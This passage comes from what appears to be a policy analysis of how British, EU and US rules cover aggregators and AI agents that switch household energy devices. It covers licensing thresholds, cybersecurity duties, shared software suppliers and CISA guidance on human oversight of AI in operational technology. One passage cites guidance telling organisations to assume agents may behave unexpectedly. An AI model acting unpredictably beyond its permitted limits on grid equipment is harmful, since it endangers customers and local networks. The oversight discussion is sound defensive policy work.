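A British aggregator does not yet need a licence to control household devices. In August 2026 the UK government decided that Ofgem, the energy regulator, should start taking licence applications in March 2027. A year later it will become an offence to control these devices without a licence or an exemption. Parliament still has to approve the regulations.

The licence covers two roles, and one company can perform both. A load controller creates a command for a device, or changes a command so that the device responds differently. A flexibility service provider signs the contract with the customer.

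Load controllers will have to use trusted data and check it for irregularities. Such a check might have caught the frozen readings in Germany. Controllers will also have to consider how their commands could harm customers, devices or the grid. Some companies objected that this duty was too broad. The government kept it but said it expects reasonable steps against foreseeable risks and will not hold companies responsible for matters beyond their control.

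Licensed load controllers must also follow the technical codes that govern the transmission and local grids. The parts of those codes that will apply to them do not exist yet, and the government is leaving their content to the bodies that run the codes. A limit on how fast a fleet may change its load would fit naturally there, so the licence's value for grid stability depends heavily on what those bodies decide to require.

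The timetable for cybersecurity is also slow. Newly licensed companies will have 18 months from March 2028 to show that they meet the security requirements. If Ofgem does not decide on an application within nine months, the applicant automatically receives a licence. This prevents a backlog from forcing companies to stop work, but a company could also receive a licence before Ofgem has finished examining it.

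The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add a second set of rules for the largest fleets. A company that controls at least 300 megawatts of smart appliances would become an operator of an essential service, according to the official factsheet *Large load controllers*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the test as one of "potential electrical control", so a company could meet the threshold even if most of its devices were idle. About 43,000 car chargers at 7 kilowatts each would reach 300 megawatts.

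Companies covered by the Bill would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72 hours, even if the incident had not yet disrupted their service. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords would return to the Bill on 7 December. The Bill was therefore close to becoming law in early December. The government began consulting on the detailed security requirements in June, in *Large Load Controllers* (2026).

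### Which AI agents would need a licence?

Under Britain's licence, a company is a load controller if it creates instructions for a device, such as "Stop charging until midnight", or constraints, such as "do not exceed 5kW demand between 5pm and 7pm". A company that only publishes a price or a weather forecast is not a load controller, because the device or its software determines the response.

The definition applies equally to commands from an employee, a fixed program or an AI agent, so an aggregator would still need a licence if it let a language model choose the charging times. The company that developed the model would probably not need one, because the aggregator would be using the model to create the commands.

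Many household agents would fall outside the licence. In August 2026 the UK government proposed exempting load control that serves only the consumer, such as charging a car when electricity is cheap. The exemption would not apply if the companies involved trade in wholesale markets, sell services to grid operators, or have contracts to supply that load control to someone who does either. The government reasons that the licence exists to support flexibility services for the grid, and that a wider scope would burden manufacturers whose products merely run efficiently.

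However, a load change affects the grid in the same way whatever its purpose, and the proposed exemption has no upper size limit. If a manufacturer's cloud software started 100,000 chargers at midnight to save their owners money, demand would rise by 700 megawatts. The chargers' random delay would slow the increase, and the Bill's separate 300-megawatt test might still cover the manufacturer, but the licence's duty to consider the grid would not apply.

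### The European Union's rules for companies and products

The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law for important industries, covers aggregation and demand response services. It usually applies to companies with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both annual turnover and assets. National authorities can add smaller companies that are especially important.

Staff numbers are a poor measure of how much load a company can switch, because an aggregator with 30 employees could control more megawatts than one with 300.

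The network code on cybersecurity, in force since June 2024, comes closer to measuring the risk itself. National authorities select companies that score above a threshold on an index of how badly an attack could affect electricity flows between countries. These can include aggregators, charging companies and critical IT suppliers. Selected companies must apply security controls and report serious attacks within four hours. Because the code concerns cross-border flows, it is less suited to a fleet that could overload one town's grid.

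The Cyber Resilience Act covers the devices regardless of how many a manufacturer sells. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Cyber Resilience Act*). Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and security flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and must send a first warning within 24 hours. The Act also requires manufacturers to oversee their suppliers (Daws, 2026, *How the EU Cyber Resilience Act governs supply chain security*). Most of the requirements for secure design apply from December 2027.

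This closes part of the gap that size thresholds leave, because one flaw can affect every charger of the same model. But a charger can be secure and still start at the same minute as all the others. The Act would not have prevented the German inverters' 50.2 Hz problem, in which every device worked as designed.

The planned code on demand response is mostly about access to markets. ACER, the agency that coordinates Europe's energy regulators, sent a draft to the European Commission in March 2025. The draft would make it easier for aggregators to sell flexibility and set out how national and local grid operators should coordinate their use of it. That coordination could help prevent the national operator's orders from overloading local lines.

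The EU's AI Act may also apply. It treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. An agent that controls protective equipment would be an obvious candidate, but one that picks the cheapest hour to charge a car might not count as a safety component. The Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but EU institutions have moved to postpone these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

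### How far US standards reach

NERC's reliability standards are mandatory, but Congress limited them to the bulk power system, which excludes facilities used for local distribution. The standards generally apply to equipment at 100 kilovolts or more. Power plants have separate thresholds, some as low as about 20 megawatts. Home batteries connect to local distribution networks at far lower voltages.

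NERC also registers companies by function, such as owning generators or operating transmission lines, but aggregating household devices is not one of those functions. A company that has to register for another reason must follow the standards for that part of its business. In October 2026, Tesla and Sunrun dispatched 745 megawatts from batteries, as much as a very large power station could supply, but the standards do not treat those batteries as a power station.

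One of NERC's cybersecurity standards gives extra protection to automatic load-shedding systems that can disconnect 300 megawatts or more under common control, the same figure as in the British Bill. The standard addresses the risk of switching many customers at once, but it covers the relays that utilities use in emergencies, not an aggregator's thermostats.

Aggregators do face other rules. FERC's Order 2222, issued in 2020, requires regional markets to admit groups of small devices with a combined size as low as 100 kilowatts. The aggregator must meet the market's metering and data requirements, and the local utility can review the devices before they take part. These rules cover whether a fleet can deliver what it sells and whether the local network can handle it, but they don't set a cybersecurity standard for the aggregator's software.

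State regulators and utilities can fill the gap through programmes and contracts. In 2024, the national association of state regulators and the US Department of Energy published cybersecurity baselines for local electricity networks and small energy devices, but these are voluntary unless a state or utility adopts them. An aggregator's duties can therefore differ from state to state.

FERC's July 2026 order on data centres shows that federal regulators can extend binding standards to loads. But data centres are easier to cover than fleets of small devices, because each is large enough to affect the grid on its own and many connect directly to high-voltage lines.

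### When fleets below the threshold add up

A size threshold saves small companies money but assumes that their fleets fail separately. Suppose four British aggregators each control 299 megawatts. None reaches the Bill's threshold, although together they control 1,196 megawatts, more than the 1,000 megawatts of automatic reserves that Britain's operator held during the 2019 power cut. Britain hopes to have 10 to 12 gigawatts of flexible demand from consumers by 2030. In principle, just over 40 companies could control all of it without any of them reaching the threshold.

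Britain's licence is meant to cover companies below 300 megawatts, but the government is considering an exemption for the smallest. It has suggested limits of 1, 5, 10 or 35 megawatts, based on the devices' rated power. It estimates that 35 megawatts is about 5,250 car chargers. Home batteries with the same total rating could cause a change of up to 70 megawatts, because they can switch from charging to discharging.

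The government expects an incident at a small load controller to be local and short. That is reasonable for the national grid, but such an incident could still overload a local network. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 chargers overloaded their local network with 7 megawatts of load, and a company controlling only those chargers would be exempt under a 10- or 35-megawatt limit. The government acknowledges this risk and considered denying the exemption to companies whose devices are clustered in one area, but concluded that such a rule would be too complex for the first phase of licensing.

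A lower threshold would not solve the problem of a shared supplier. If five aggregators that each control 200 megawatts use the same control software, a faulty update could affect 1,000 megawatts. If the supplier never creates commands itself, it would not need a load control licence.

The British Bill would partly address this. Regulators could designate high-impact companies as "critical suppliers" and give them security duties equivalent to those of companies already regulated, according to Taylor Wessing. In the Bill as introduced, however, this power depended on whom the supplier served, so if all five aggregators were below 300 megawatts, their software supplier might not qualify through them. The Bill would also cover many companies that manage other firms' IT systems. In August 2026 the government floated a further power to bar essential services from buying from risky vendors, according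 to Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (2026).

The same reasoning applies to a language model that several aggregators use. To decide whether its developer is a critical supplier, regulators would need to know which fleets depend on the model, and they could not learn that from each company's megawatt total.

### Official guidance on AI and physical equipment

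Guidance on AI goes further than the law does. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and software, including SCADA, that control physical equipment.

The guidance holds people responsible for safety even when they use AI, and recommends keeping a person involved in decisions that could affect safety. It says language models are almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions. It also tells operators to plan for the AI to fail. Staff should be able to bypass or switch off the AI and continue with conventional or manual control, and they need enough practice to do so.

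To follow this advice, an aggregator could realistically have a person approve a schedule for the whole fleet, or the limits within which agents may act. A person could not approve every command, because the agents in a large fleet could make hundreds of thousands of decisions a day. The aggregator also needs to design the fallback carefully, so that devices do not all return to their default settings at once when staff switch off the AI.

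*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, 2026 guidance on AI agents from CISA, Australia's cyber security agency and other partners, advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks and give agents no more access than they need. It also tells them to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and reversible actions ahead of efficiency. Reversing an action is hard for an aggregator, because cancelling a wrong command to thousands of heaters can cause a second sudden change in load.

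Both documents are voluntary. The 2026 guidance covers agents in general, so it is not a direct successor to the document on operational technology. Neither limits how many megawatts an agent may switch.

In Britain, a government amendment to the Bill could lead to firmer rules. Ministers tabled it on 19 October 2026 to help the government learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation would later set out the details.

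### The case against heavier duties

The British government's analysis suggests that the licence would sometimes cost smaller companies more than 10% of their revenue. Large companies often have security staff and compliance procedures already, while a new aggregator has to create them. If these costs drove small companies out, a few large platforms could control most of the devices, which would make a single mistake more dangerous.

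Only ten respondents commented on the government's assumptions about cybersecurity costs. Seven confirmed its estimates and two thought them too low. Most of those who answered the question described themselves as large load controllers, so their answers provide little evidence of what a start-up would pay.

Companies can also face overlapping British and EU requirements, as Flack (2026) describes in *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*. Some respondents to the British government's consultation warned that broad licensing could lead manufacturers to remove or scale back smart features. In *Smart Secure Electricity Systems*, Ofgem promises to waive some licence conditions for energy suppliers whose existing licences already protect customers well enough.

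Losing flexible devices would also harm the grid, since the same fleets can prevent power cuts, as demand response did near Baltimore in 2025. Energy Systems Catapult's *Response to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero’s consultation* argues for rules that are proportionate to the risk and apply only to those who control load. Proportionate rules are sensible, but applying them only to those who control load could leave out a software supplier whose mistake affects every aggregator that uses its software.

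These objections are strongest against making every small aggregator meet the standards of a large one. They are weaker against duties on shared suppliers, because regulating one platform may cost less than regulating the ten small companies that depend on it. The British government has suggested another option, requiring a basic security certificate from exempt load controllers, but it concedes that Ofgem might have little ability to check that they continue to comply.
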